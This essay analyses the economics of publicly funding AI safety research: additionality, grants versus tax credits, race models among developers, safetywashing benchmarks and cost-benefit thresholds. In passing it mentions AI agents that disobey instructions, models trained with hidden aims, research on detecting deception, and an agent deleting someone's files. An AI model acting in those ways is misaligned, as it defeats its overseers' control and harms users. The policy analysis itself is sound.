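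Suppose 100 people do a certain kind of safety research for £200,000 a year each, and the government provides £4 million to hire 20 more. Employers can find only 10 who are qualified, and competition for them raises everyone's pay to about £218,000. Total spending has gone up by the full £4 million, so additionality measured by spending is 1, but the field has gained only 10 researchers instead of the 20 the government wanted.

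Goolsbee used American wage data and found especially large effects on the pay of defence-related scientists, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. As a result, the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve could be 30% to 50% too high. If the same correction applied to the 60 cents that Appelt and colleagues found, the real increase in research would be worth 40 to 46 cents. Employers without subsidies also have to pay more for scientists, so they may do less research of their own.

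Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think this is less of a problem in Britain because inventors can move there from abroad. That helps a government that wants more research done in Britain, but hiring a safety researcher away from a laboratory in California adds little to the world's safety research. Grants that train new researchers would add more, though only after several years.

AI systems may reduce the shortage of experienced researchers sooner. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models and covered capability work as well as safety. If safety research is changing at a similar pace, grant recipients who can't hire enough experienced people will be able to give more work to AI systems, and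 less of the money will go to higher salaries. People who can supervise the work and recognise wrong answers will still be scarce.

The same change makes computing power more important, because AI systems need it to do the research as well as to run the experiments. A programme the size of the Alignment Project is far too small to affect the world price of computing, but when that price is high, each grant buys fewer experiments. Some of the money for outside research also goes to developers, because outside researchers often pay to use the developers' models.

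Using computing power can cost a developer more than the price it pays for it. Suppose an hour on a chip costs £2 and brings in £5 from customers. If the developer has no spare chips, each hour it uses for a safety experiment costs it £5 in lost sales. A 20% credit on the £2 price gives back 40p, only 8% of those lost sales. A developer that was short of chips might therefore ignore a credit that looked generous.

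### Comparing the instruments

A government can pay for more safety research in several ways. The ranking below is a judgement, because none of these studies compares all five instruments or tests them on AI safety.

| Instrument | Expected additionality | How it could replace private money |
|---|---|---|
| Computing access for outsiders | High | Developers already give some away |
| Grants to outsiders for named projects | Fairly high | Officials choose projects that would have found another funder |
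| Matched funds | Medium to high | The developer's share comes out of its existing safety budget |
| Prizes | Very uncertain | The winner would have solved the problem anyway |
| Credits to large developers for spending above a past level | Low to medium | Safety budgets were growing anyway, or the developer relabels other work |

Computing access comes first because many outside researchers have no other way to run a large experiment. Developers offer some credits, such as the $50,000 from Thinking Machines, so public money would add most by supporting larger projects. It would also suit researchers who look for faults in a developer's products and don't want to depend on that developer for computing power. The provider would still have to check that researchers weren't using the computing power to make models more capable.

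Grants work best when officials don't specify too much. The US Air Force used to ask small companies for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. According to Howell's summary, winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology and increased the company's patents and venture capital, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. A safety programme could set a broad aim, such as detecting deception, and let researchers propose the methods.

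Applying for grants also takes researchers' time. Fornaro cites a recent Finnish study which found that application costs made research grants harmful overall, while tax credits were beneficial. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first 60 grants. If each took £5,000 worth of work, the total was at least £4 million, or about 15% of the project's £27 million. Short first-round applications would reduce this cost.

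Tax credits avoid most of that work but give officials less control over which research gets funded. Bajgar and Criscuolo, who also worked on the 19-country study, recommend tax incentives to encourage private investment in general and grants to guide its direction. Some companies also have to wait for the money. Coughter reports that American companies can use only about 56% of the value of their federal research credits immediately, because those that owe too little tax can't get the rest in cash.

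A credit that covers only spending above a past level should add more research per pound than a credit on all spending, and Fornaro reports some international evidence that it does. The table shows why for a developer that spent £10 million on safety the year before, assuming a 20% credit persuades it to spend 10% more than it otherwise would have.

| | Credit on all spending | Credit on spending above £10 million |
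|---|---|---|
| Budget would have stayed at £10 million | Costs £2.2 million, adds £1 million | Costs £0.2 million, adds £1 million |
| Additionality | 0.45 | 5 |
| Budget would have doubled to £20 million | Costs £4.4 million, adds £2 million | Costs £2.4 million, adds £2 million |
| Additionality | 0.45 | 0.83 |

If the developer's budget was going to double anyway, the credit on increases is still better, but most of its advantage is gone. AI companies grow so quickly that last year's spending is a poor guide to what they would have spent this year without the credit. Updating the threshold every year creates a different problem, because £1 million of extra spending would earn the developer £200,000 now but raise next year's threshold, which could cost it £200,000 then. If the developer is as unresponsive as the large, research-intensive companies in the 19-country study, the credit adds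 almost no research under either design.

Matched funds can add more to safety research than the government pays. Suppose the government and a developer each put £10 million into university research that nobody else would have funded. If the developer would otherwise have spent half of its £10 million on other safety research, the public money adds £15 million. If the developer takes the whole amount from its own safety budget, the public money adds £10 million. The government should therefore find out where the developer's share came from. Several American states give tax credits to "angel" investors, who put their own money into start-ups. The credits raised the number of these investments by about 18%, but Howell and colleagues found no increase in new high-tech companies or jobs, partly because company insiders and founders' relatives were claiming the credits for investments they would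 have made anyway.

The effect of prizes on research is the hardest to predict. A £1 million prize might persuade five teams to spend £400,000 each, which would give an additionality of 2 if none of them had planned to do the work. It might also go to a developer that was about to publish the answer anyway. Because prizes pay nothing in advance, they are least useful to the small, cash-poor groups that would benefit most from a grant. They also need a target that judges can check. A prize could reward a method for finding hidden aims that the judges have trained into test models, but it would be hard to write rules for a prize for making AI safe.

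## Whether subsidised research at developers lowers the risk

A subsidy can increase safety research without making the public safer. Suppose a developer finds a better way to catch agents that disobey instructions. It could use the method to make its current agents safer, or to release a riskier agent that it would otherwise have held back. Its rivals may also speed up if they think it has gained an advantage.

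Economists have studied these reactions with mathematical models in which developers compete to build a very powerful AI system and share the risk of a disaster. The models help show when a subsidy might do good or harm, but most of their numbers are assumptions. Some models examine money or computing power that a developer can use for anything, and others examine effort that goes only into safety. A safety grant can increase both, because any part of it that replaces the developer's own safety spending frees money for capabilities.

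### Money a developer can use for anything

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens to safety when computing power gets cheaper. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between safety and capability. A developer with a more capable system is more likely to win a prize, but a disaster would hurt everyone. For each developer:

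capability = *B* × (computing for capability)^*β*

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × (computing for safety)^*α* ÷ (capability)^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly each responds to more computing, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as capability rises.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and cheaper computing leads a developer to buy four times as much for both safety and capability. Its effective safety effort and capability both double. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If *θ* is 1, they stay the same. If *θ* is 2, they halve, so a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 82%. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only if *α* is greater than *θ* × *β*. They checked this and their other results by computer for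 many combinations of values, but did not prove them.

A government could also help just one developer. Unless *θ* is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, but a very large one makes it very unlikely. With a large enough subsidy, rivals can hardly compete, so the recipient can stop worrying about them and spend heavily on safety. With a smaller one, the rivals stay in the race and may cut corners to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though they were playing a game rather than running a company.

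The very large subsidy isn't practical. In Jensen and colleagues' examples, moderate subsidies halve the recipient's computing price. Anthropic has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, so paying half would cost about $400 billion, and a subsidy large enough to drive out its rivals could cost more. The result also depends on the prize being fixed. A real developer earns more from a better model even without rivals, so it would have reason to keep pushing capabilities after it had won.

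In the model, supporting the developer that cares most about safety isn't reliably the government's best choice. It is better if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but it can be worse if their views are closer. Jensen and colleagues also tried a version in which one developer expects a disaster to harm it more. For many parameter values, the government does better to subsidise the less worried developer, because that developer is quicker to cut corners when it falls behind. Once it is ahead, it can put more into safety, and its more worried rival won't take as many risks to catch up.

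The effect of subsidies also depends on the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can make AGI less likely to cause a disaster once it arrives if there are few companies, but they make a disaster more likely if the number of companies is above a critical level.

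Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of competitors is below the critical number. If it is above, they expect to lose but race anyway. A disaster would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This would be politically difficult because competition authorities usually try to increase the number of companies in a market.

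A government could instead build AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more careful. But the project would be another competitor, and in their model more competitors make the race faster and riskier. It would therefore have to stay cautious even if a rival country seemed to be getting ahead.

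These results are mainly a reason to avoid very large transfers, such as a tax credit worth billions or cheap computing for a whole industry. A safety grant might free up a few million pounds, which will not noticeably change the race for a developer as rich as Anthropic.

### Effort that goes only into safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if every developer has to do more safety research. Three developers race through a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. Danger grows with capability and the speed of development, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In the model, a year of safety research at the starting rate removes 64% of the danger at every later stage.

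At the start, each developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and they are judgements rather than measurements. The table compares more safety research with a rule that sets one common pace for all three developers.

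| Share of computing for safety | Pace of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Developers race | 75.0% |
| 25% | Developers race | 53.6% |
| 5% | Common pace, at most 12 months' delay | 47% |
| 5% | Common pace, no limit on delay | 5.8% |
| 25% | Common pace, no limit on delay | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, five times as much safety research lowers the risk, but developers offset some of the benefit by racing faster. Their capability research rises to 75% of their computing, leaving nothing for customers. The model may exaggerate this response because it leaves out developers' need for revenue, which would make real developers less willing to stop serving customers.

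The 5.8% and 4.1% figures, which make a common pace look far better, assume an extreme slowdown. With 5% of computing for safety, the best common pace cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing and lengthens the 18 months to 69 months. Limiting the delay to a year makes the comparison fairer, and a common pace then lowers the risk only a little more than the extra safety research does.

Developers race in this model because each keeps the whole gain from arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. A racing developer will accept another month's delay only if that removes 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require.

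Gan also considers safety research that becomes more productive, which is closer to what a successful grant might achieve. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. For productivity improvements of 25% to 100%, this speed-up cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. If the same were true of a small grant, research that would prevent £3 million of harm at an unchanged pace would prevent only £2 million to £2.2 million. This lowers *b*, the benefit from each £1 of added research, but by much less than the uncertainty about *b*.

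Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that safety advances at a steady rate whatever developers do, as it might if all safety research happened at universities. In their model, two developers choose how fast to improve their systems. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only once either system goes beyond what safety research can handle.

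If getting ahead of safety research is only slightly dangerous, both developers race. If it is very dangerous, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing throughout no longer makes sense for them. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, because each developer will do what it expects the other to do.

Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, since a developer that advances capabilities only as fast as safety allows gives up less growth. But if danger rises gradually as capabilities move ahead of safety, racing can continue even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can, because racing developers would be only slightly ahead of safety and would face little danger. If getting even slightly ahead brought a large danger at once, fast enough safety research would end the race.

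Economists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can slow developers. In Tan's model, developers race as if there were no danger, however large it is, because a disaster would hurt the winner and loser equally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, so if one slows down, the other may too. New evidence that AI is dangerous would encourage restraint in their model but not in Tan's. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can keep new systems hidden for longer. This is a reason to subsidise methods for checking what unreleased models can do, since no developer has much reason to create them for its rivals' benefit.

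Better testing also has mixed effects in the model from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), where it can make premature release either more or less likely. Two developers can each release a system now and win more of the market, or spend a period testing it first. When tests are poor, a developer may prefer to wait and see whether its rival's product causes harm. More accurate tests leave it less to learn from waiting, so a rival's early release gives it more reason to release early as well.

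### Research that improves safety and capability together

Jensen and colleagues' formula also applies to projects that raise both *A*, the productivity of safety work, and *B*, the productivity of capability work. Suppose a project raises *A* by 20% and *B* by 10%, and the developer's spending stays the same. If *θ* is 1, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 9%. If *θ* is 2, they fall by about 1%, even though the project helped safety work twice as much as capability work.

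Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before a more powerful one replaces it.

Officials who want to avoid subsidising capabilities need a way to recognise safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings were identical, and −100% means they were reversed.

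| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

A developer could raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as safety progress. A subsidy that rewarded those scores would mostly pay developers for what they were doing anyway. The negative figures suggest that some problems were getting worse as models improved, so ordinary progress wouldn't solve them. But a low or negative correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, and none of these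 figures shows how much a particular research project helps capabilities.

The models in that study are now well out of date, but later work also finds that more capable models are not necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. The correlation between a model's safety on this measure and its general quality was only about 0.10.

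Choosing a better benchmark is hard because safety benchmarks often give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same safety label, such as "bias", often ranked models quite differently, while those for a given capability mostly ranked them similarly. This may be because safety has many parts rather than because the benchmarks are badly made.

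*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a more worrying problem in tests of AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. On another benchmark, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models. But it labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe, and it may have completed less of the harmful tasks partly because it wasn't capable enough to finish them.

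### Paying developers or independent researchers

A developer's own researchers can study its unreleased models and private training records, but competition gives the developer reasons to withhold some of their findings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds proof of a dangerous capability. If the developer issues a warning, people can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the developer is ahead and speed up. Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, which OpenAI's chief executive called "fear-based marketing".

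Developers with the most valuable leads lose most when a rival speeds up, so they more often stay silent about dangers they find, even though their models may matter most. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced developers report the danger they find, compared with 28% of less advanced ones.

Independent researchers have no lead over other developers to protect. They can also compare several developers' models, as Gray Swan does with cheating, and study harms that a developer would rather not document. But if they need a developer's permission to use its models, they may worry about losing it after publishing a critical report.

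According to AISI's tests, open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones at cyberattacks. Independent groups studying such abilities can therefore download a fairly recent model, alter it and publish the results without anyone's permission. They still can't study the newest closed models this way.

Paying independent researchers also avoids giving developers spare money for capabilities, unless the research replaces work that a developer would have done. In Gan's model, developers would still race faster, because they speed up in response to better safety knowledge, whoever produced it. The research may also go unused.

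Independent researchers are therefore the better choice for most grants. Subsidising a developer is easiest to defend when the work depends on its private training records or unreleased models, and when the results would help other developers. Even then, the government could pay outsiders to do the work inside the company, or require the developer to pay for it. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows that outsiders can study a developer's agents in detail when they have enough access.

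### What conditions on a grant could fix

The government can make a grant to a developer more useful by attaching conditions. It could require the developer to maintain its existing safety budget and let auditors check. That would limit how much of the grant ends up paying for capabilities, although a fast-growing developer might have increased its safety budget anyway. If the grant is computing power, the government could reserve it for the safety team. The developer would also have to show that it hadn't taken away chips the team already had.

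Given Wang and colleagues' results, a sensible funder would base payment on several tests, include harmless cases so that a model can't do well by calling everything unsafe, and keep some tests secret until the end. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and a funder could require this too.

The contract should also stop the developer from blocking publication just because the results are embarrassing. For a general safety method, the government can require publication. Evidence of a dangerous capability needs more care because publishing it can lead rivals to speed up. In Ding's example, voluntary public warnings reduce the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points without any reward and by 0.039 points with the best reward. A reward nearly twice as large as the best one lowers the reduction to 0.024 points because rivals speed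 up more often, and an even larger one makes accidents more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

Ding finds that it helps to offer the developer the same reward for confidentially telling only the people who need to fix the problem. When the reward is set at nearly twice its best level, this option cuts the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk rises to 0.159 points. These figures come from invented values, but the design is easy to copy. A grant could pay as much for a confidential report to AISI as for a public announcement, with publication after the danger has passed.

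A grant could also require the developer to use what it discovers. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a set level of safety in return for cheaper computing. This would fix one weakness of their simple subsidy, which lets the developer spend its savings on capabilities. But someone would have to measure that level, which is hard, as the disagreements between benchmarks show.

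Conditions on a grant to one developer can do little to slow the race. In Gan's calibration, if one of the three developers cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same rule applied to all three. UChicago Harris reports that competitors should slow down too if one company makes a convincing commitment, but in Gan's model that depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, if one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

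A government could offer the same terms to every leading developer and pay only if all of them accepted, but the payments would have to be enormous. AISI's budget for 2025/26 was less than 2% of what Anthropic took in during an average month in the third quarter of 2026, and no developer would delay an important model for a share of that budget. The White House Accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so a common limit would need a new agreement or a law.

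## The test worked through with numbers

A subsidy to a large developer passes the strict test only if the research it adds is worth more than the public money spent plus the damage from raising that money. For research on catastrophes, most of the value comes from lives saved, which governments already price when deciding how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not what they would sell their lives for. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

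### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applied this figure of $10 million a life to the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones began with covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home. At that value of a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

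That is what removing the whole risk would be worth. How much to spend also depends on how far spending lowers the risk:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's rough figure is 0.01, so doubling the spending would remove a little under 1% of the risk. The risk is 1% over the next two decades. The value of remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the 2023 American average of $56,000 a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%.

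In the baseline of Jones's fuller model, a 1% risk arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's slides from August 2025. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, but that figure changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
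|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or little can be done about it. In the baseline, the best level falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

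The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), has the same main conclusions. Jones repeated them to Stanford's business school in January 2026. According to Gilson (2026), Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Doubts about the answer

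The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $49 trillion at the 2026 level of GDP. In the model, this lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is equivalent to saving 1.1 million Americans. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $11 trillion. Jones's equations appear to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one year. If they included all ten years of lost consumption, the best level of spending would be zero in the baseline and in more than a third of the simulations.

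The rough calculation holds up better. Spreading the 1.8% over ten years gives 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion, which is still more than 100 times Fox's 2025 estimate of global spending on alignment. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without counting the interests of distant generations.

But the inputs are judgements. In slides from July 2025, Jones used an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, instead of 0.01 and 1%. The result is 1.8% either way, but changing only one of the numbers tenfold would have made it 18% or 0.18%. Jones supports the 1% risk with a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari warns that the wording of such questions can influence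 the answers, and that people are bad at judging small probabilities.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also asks what a government should do when it doesn't know the probabilities. A cautious government might plan for the worst plausible case. It should then spend more than Jones suggests if the worst case is a high risk that research can reduce, and less if the worst case is research that does nothing or makes AI more dangerous.

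The model also treats human extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) doubts that governments act as if they believed this. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects every other country too.

A bigger limitation for a decision about subsidies is that Jones estimates total spending on reducing the risk, regardless of who pays or what they buy. The total could include slowing AI development, and Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development as well as safety. Jones suggests taxing the chips that developers use and spending the revenue on safety research. Someone could accept every number in the model and still favor taxing developers rather than subsidizing them.

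### The extra cost of public funds

Taxes discourage work and, as an article from the Cato Institute points out, take time and money to comply with. Samuelson's condition for public goods leaves out both effects, as Bastani (2024) explains in *The Marginal Value of Public Funds*.

*The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* (1976) put the extra cost at 9 to 16 cents per dollar for American taxes on wages. The official American figure is 25 cents, from OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, the White House budget office's 1992 rules for cost-benefit analysis. Under these rules, officials are supposed to show how a project's net benefits change when they multiply public spending by 1.25.

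The 25-cent figure is still in use, although the studies behind it are more than 30 years old. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023) replaced the 1992 rules and kept the figure, but made the calculation optional and warned that the studies' assumptions may often not apply. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) brought the 1992 rules back, and Vought, the director of the budget office, was still updating them in March 2026 (*2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*).

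Academic economists often put the extra cost of raising a dollar in tax at 30 cents. Finkelstein and Hendren (2020), in *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference*, joke that everyone "in the know" uses 0.3, or 0.5 if they feel pessimistic, and call the resulting multiplier a "smudge factor". Bas Jacobs argues in a 2018 article, "The marginal cost of public funds is one at the optimal tax system", that a well-designed tax has no extra cost (a cost of one) because the benefit of reducing inequality offsets the damage the tax does. Real tax systems may be some way from that ideal.

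### A $1 billion scheme for developers

Suppose the American government pays AI developers $1 billion for research on preventing catastrophes. That sum would fund CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, for a century at its 2026 budget.

With an extra cost of 0.3 and no weight on gains to the developers' owners, the scheme must produce $1.3 billion in benefits. At $10 million a life, that is 130 lives. There are about 340 million Americans, so the scheme breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 130 in 340 million, or about 1 in 2.6 million. For example, a 1% risk would have to fall to about 0.99996%.

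The research the scheme adds has to produce the whole improvement. That research amounts to $500 million if additionality is one half, but only $100 million if it is a tenth.

The choice of extra cost makes surprisingly little difference.

| Extra cost per $1 of tax | Benefits needed | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Jacobs's ideal tax system) | $1.00 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 0.09 (the lowest 1976 estimate) | $1.09 billion | 1 in 3.1 million |
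| 0.25 (OMB) | $1.25 billion | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 0.30 (the usual rule of thumb) | $1.30 billion | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 0.50 (the pessimistic one) | $1.50 billion | 1 in 2.3 million |

Other assumptions change the bar a little more. If the owners' $500 million gain counts in full, as in the lenient test, the research has to save only 80 lives, and the bar falls to 1 in 4.3 million. If the catastrophe would happen ten years from now and officials discount at the 7% a year in OMB's 1992 rules, a life saved then counts for about half as much, and the bar rises to about 1 in 1.3 million.

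These changes matter far less than the disagreement about how much $500 million of research can reduce the risk. Jones's own assumptions give two very different answers. In the baseline of the full model, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If $500 million reduced the risk proportionately, it would fall by about 1 in 25 million. The benefits would be worth less than $140 million, and the scheme would fail the test badly.

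The rough effectiveness figure of 0.01 gives a much better result. Fox's estimate of worldwide spending on alignment was just under $400 million a year, so another $500 million would more than double it. This would remove about 0.8% of a 1% risk, a fall of roughly 1 in 12,000. The benefits would be worth about $275 billion, more than 200 times what the scheme needs.

The second answer is probably closer to the truth for a sum this small. In Jones's full model, the first $500 million achieves hardly more than any other $500 million in a programme of trillions, but a sensible funder would start with the best projects. Even so, the effectiveness of 0.01 is a guess, and nobody has shown that doubling safety research would remove 1% of the risk, or any other share.

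The fall in risk needed to justify the scheme is so small that cost hardly matters to anyone who expects the research to make a noticeable difference. A supporter who expects the risk to fall by 1 in 100,000 expects $34 billion of benefits and would still support the scheme at ten times the cost. Someone who expects no fall would object even if taxes did no damage to the economy. Neither would change their mind based on whether the extra cost is 25 cents or 50 cents.

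This should encourage officials but also make them suspicious of the calculation. Almost any project that claims to reduce catastrophic risk can pass if its supporters can choose the probability. Nobody could check afterwards whether the risk had fallen from 1% to 0.99996%. Officials would do better to ask for evidence they can check, such as whether the research produced a method that works on real models and whether developers adopted it.

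### If the scheme makes AI more dangerous

Since a small reduction in risk is enough to justify a subsidy, a small increase is enough to make it harmful. A scheme can raise the risk because developers may race faster when they have better safety methods, or may spend the money they save on capabilities. At $10 million a life, a rise in risk of 1 in 2.6 million does $1.3 billion of harm.

Suppose that the added research would lower the risk by 1 in a million if developers didn't react. This is worth $3.4 billion.

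| Rise in risk from faster development | Net benefit of the scheme |
|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion |
| 1 in 2 million | $0.4 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | −$1.3 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 | −$4.7 billion |

The scheme fails if faster development raises the risk by more than about 1 in 1.6 million, which would take a 1% risk to about 1.00006%. The $500 million that the subsidy frees up is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing power, but even a small effect on the race could raise the risk by that much.

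In Gan's model of the race, developers cancel about a third of the benefit of better safety methods by speeding up. That would leave about $2.2 billion of benefits here, and the scheme would still pass. It would fail if the research also directly helped developers build more capable models, or if the subsidy led several companies to speed up at once. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observes that many people who work on reducing AI risk think that others in the field have been increasing it. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000.)

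If AI is ten times as dangerous as Jones assumes, a method that removes a given share of the risk is worth ten times as much, but a race that adds a given share also does ten times as much harm. A larger estimate of the danger therefore doesn't show which effect is bigger. The government can learn more about that from the project's design. For example, a grant for testing whether existing models help people make weapons is less likely to speed up the race than a grant for making agents more reliable.

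### Other uses of the same money

A scheme that passes the test can still be a poor use of $1 billion if something else would do more good. Finkelstein and Hendren recommend comparing policies by their benefits per dollar of net cost to the government, which includes any effect on tax revenue. If developers paid 21% tax on the $500 million they saved, for instance, the government would get $105 million back and the net cost would be $895 million. A fall in risk of 1 in a million would produce about $3.80 of benefits per dollar of net cost, leaving out the owners' gains. The government should prefer a policy that produces $5 per dollar for the same people.

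Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because it also protects against a small chance of an enormous disaster. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion over about ten years and halved the danger, partly through a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. This implies that the government valued an American life at about $750,000. Chevalier's calculation treats an asteroid that could destroy a city as if it would kill the whole population. Leaving those asteroids out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below $10 million.

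The government may have been spending too little on asteroids. A 2023 survey that Chevalier cites found that only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on the problem. But if Americans are really willing to pay $750,000, the $1 billion scheme would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 2.6 million.

The bar looks even lower when compared with spending on global health. The charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, so another $1 billion would save 200,000 people if they could spend it equally well. A fall of 1 in 2.6 million in the risk of human extinction would save an expected 3,000 or so of the world's 8 billion people. The AI scheme would have to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000 to save as many people now alive as the charities would. People who give weight to future generations would accept a smaller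 reduction, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

A minister with a budget for AI safety probably can't spend it on malaria nets, so the more realistic alternative is to fund outside researchers. If additionality is 0.8 for them and 0.5 for developers, $1 billion adds $800 million of research outside the companies or $500 million inside. The developers' research would have to be more than 1.6 times as valuable per dollar to be the better choice. It might be that valuable if it required access to unreleased models, though the government could also make developers pay for some of that work.

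### Ordinary harms

The test is much harder to pass for everyday failures, such as an agent that deletes somebody's files or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The scheme still needs $1.3 billion of benefits, equivalent to saving 130 lives, which is a tiny fraction of a population but a lot of people to save from one kind of chatbot error.

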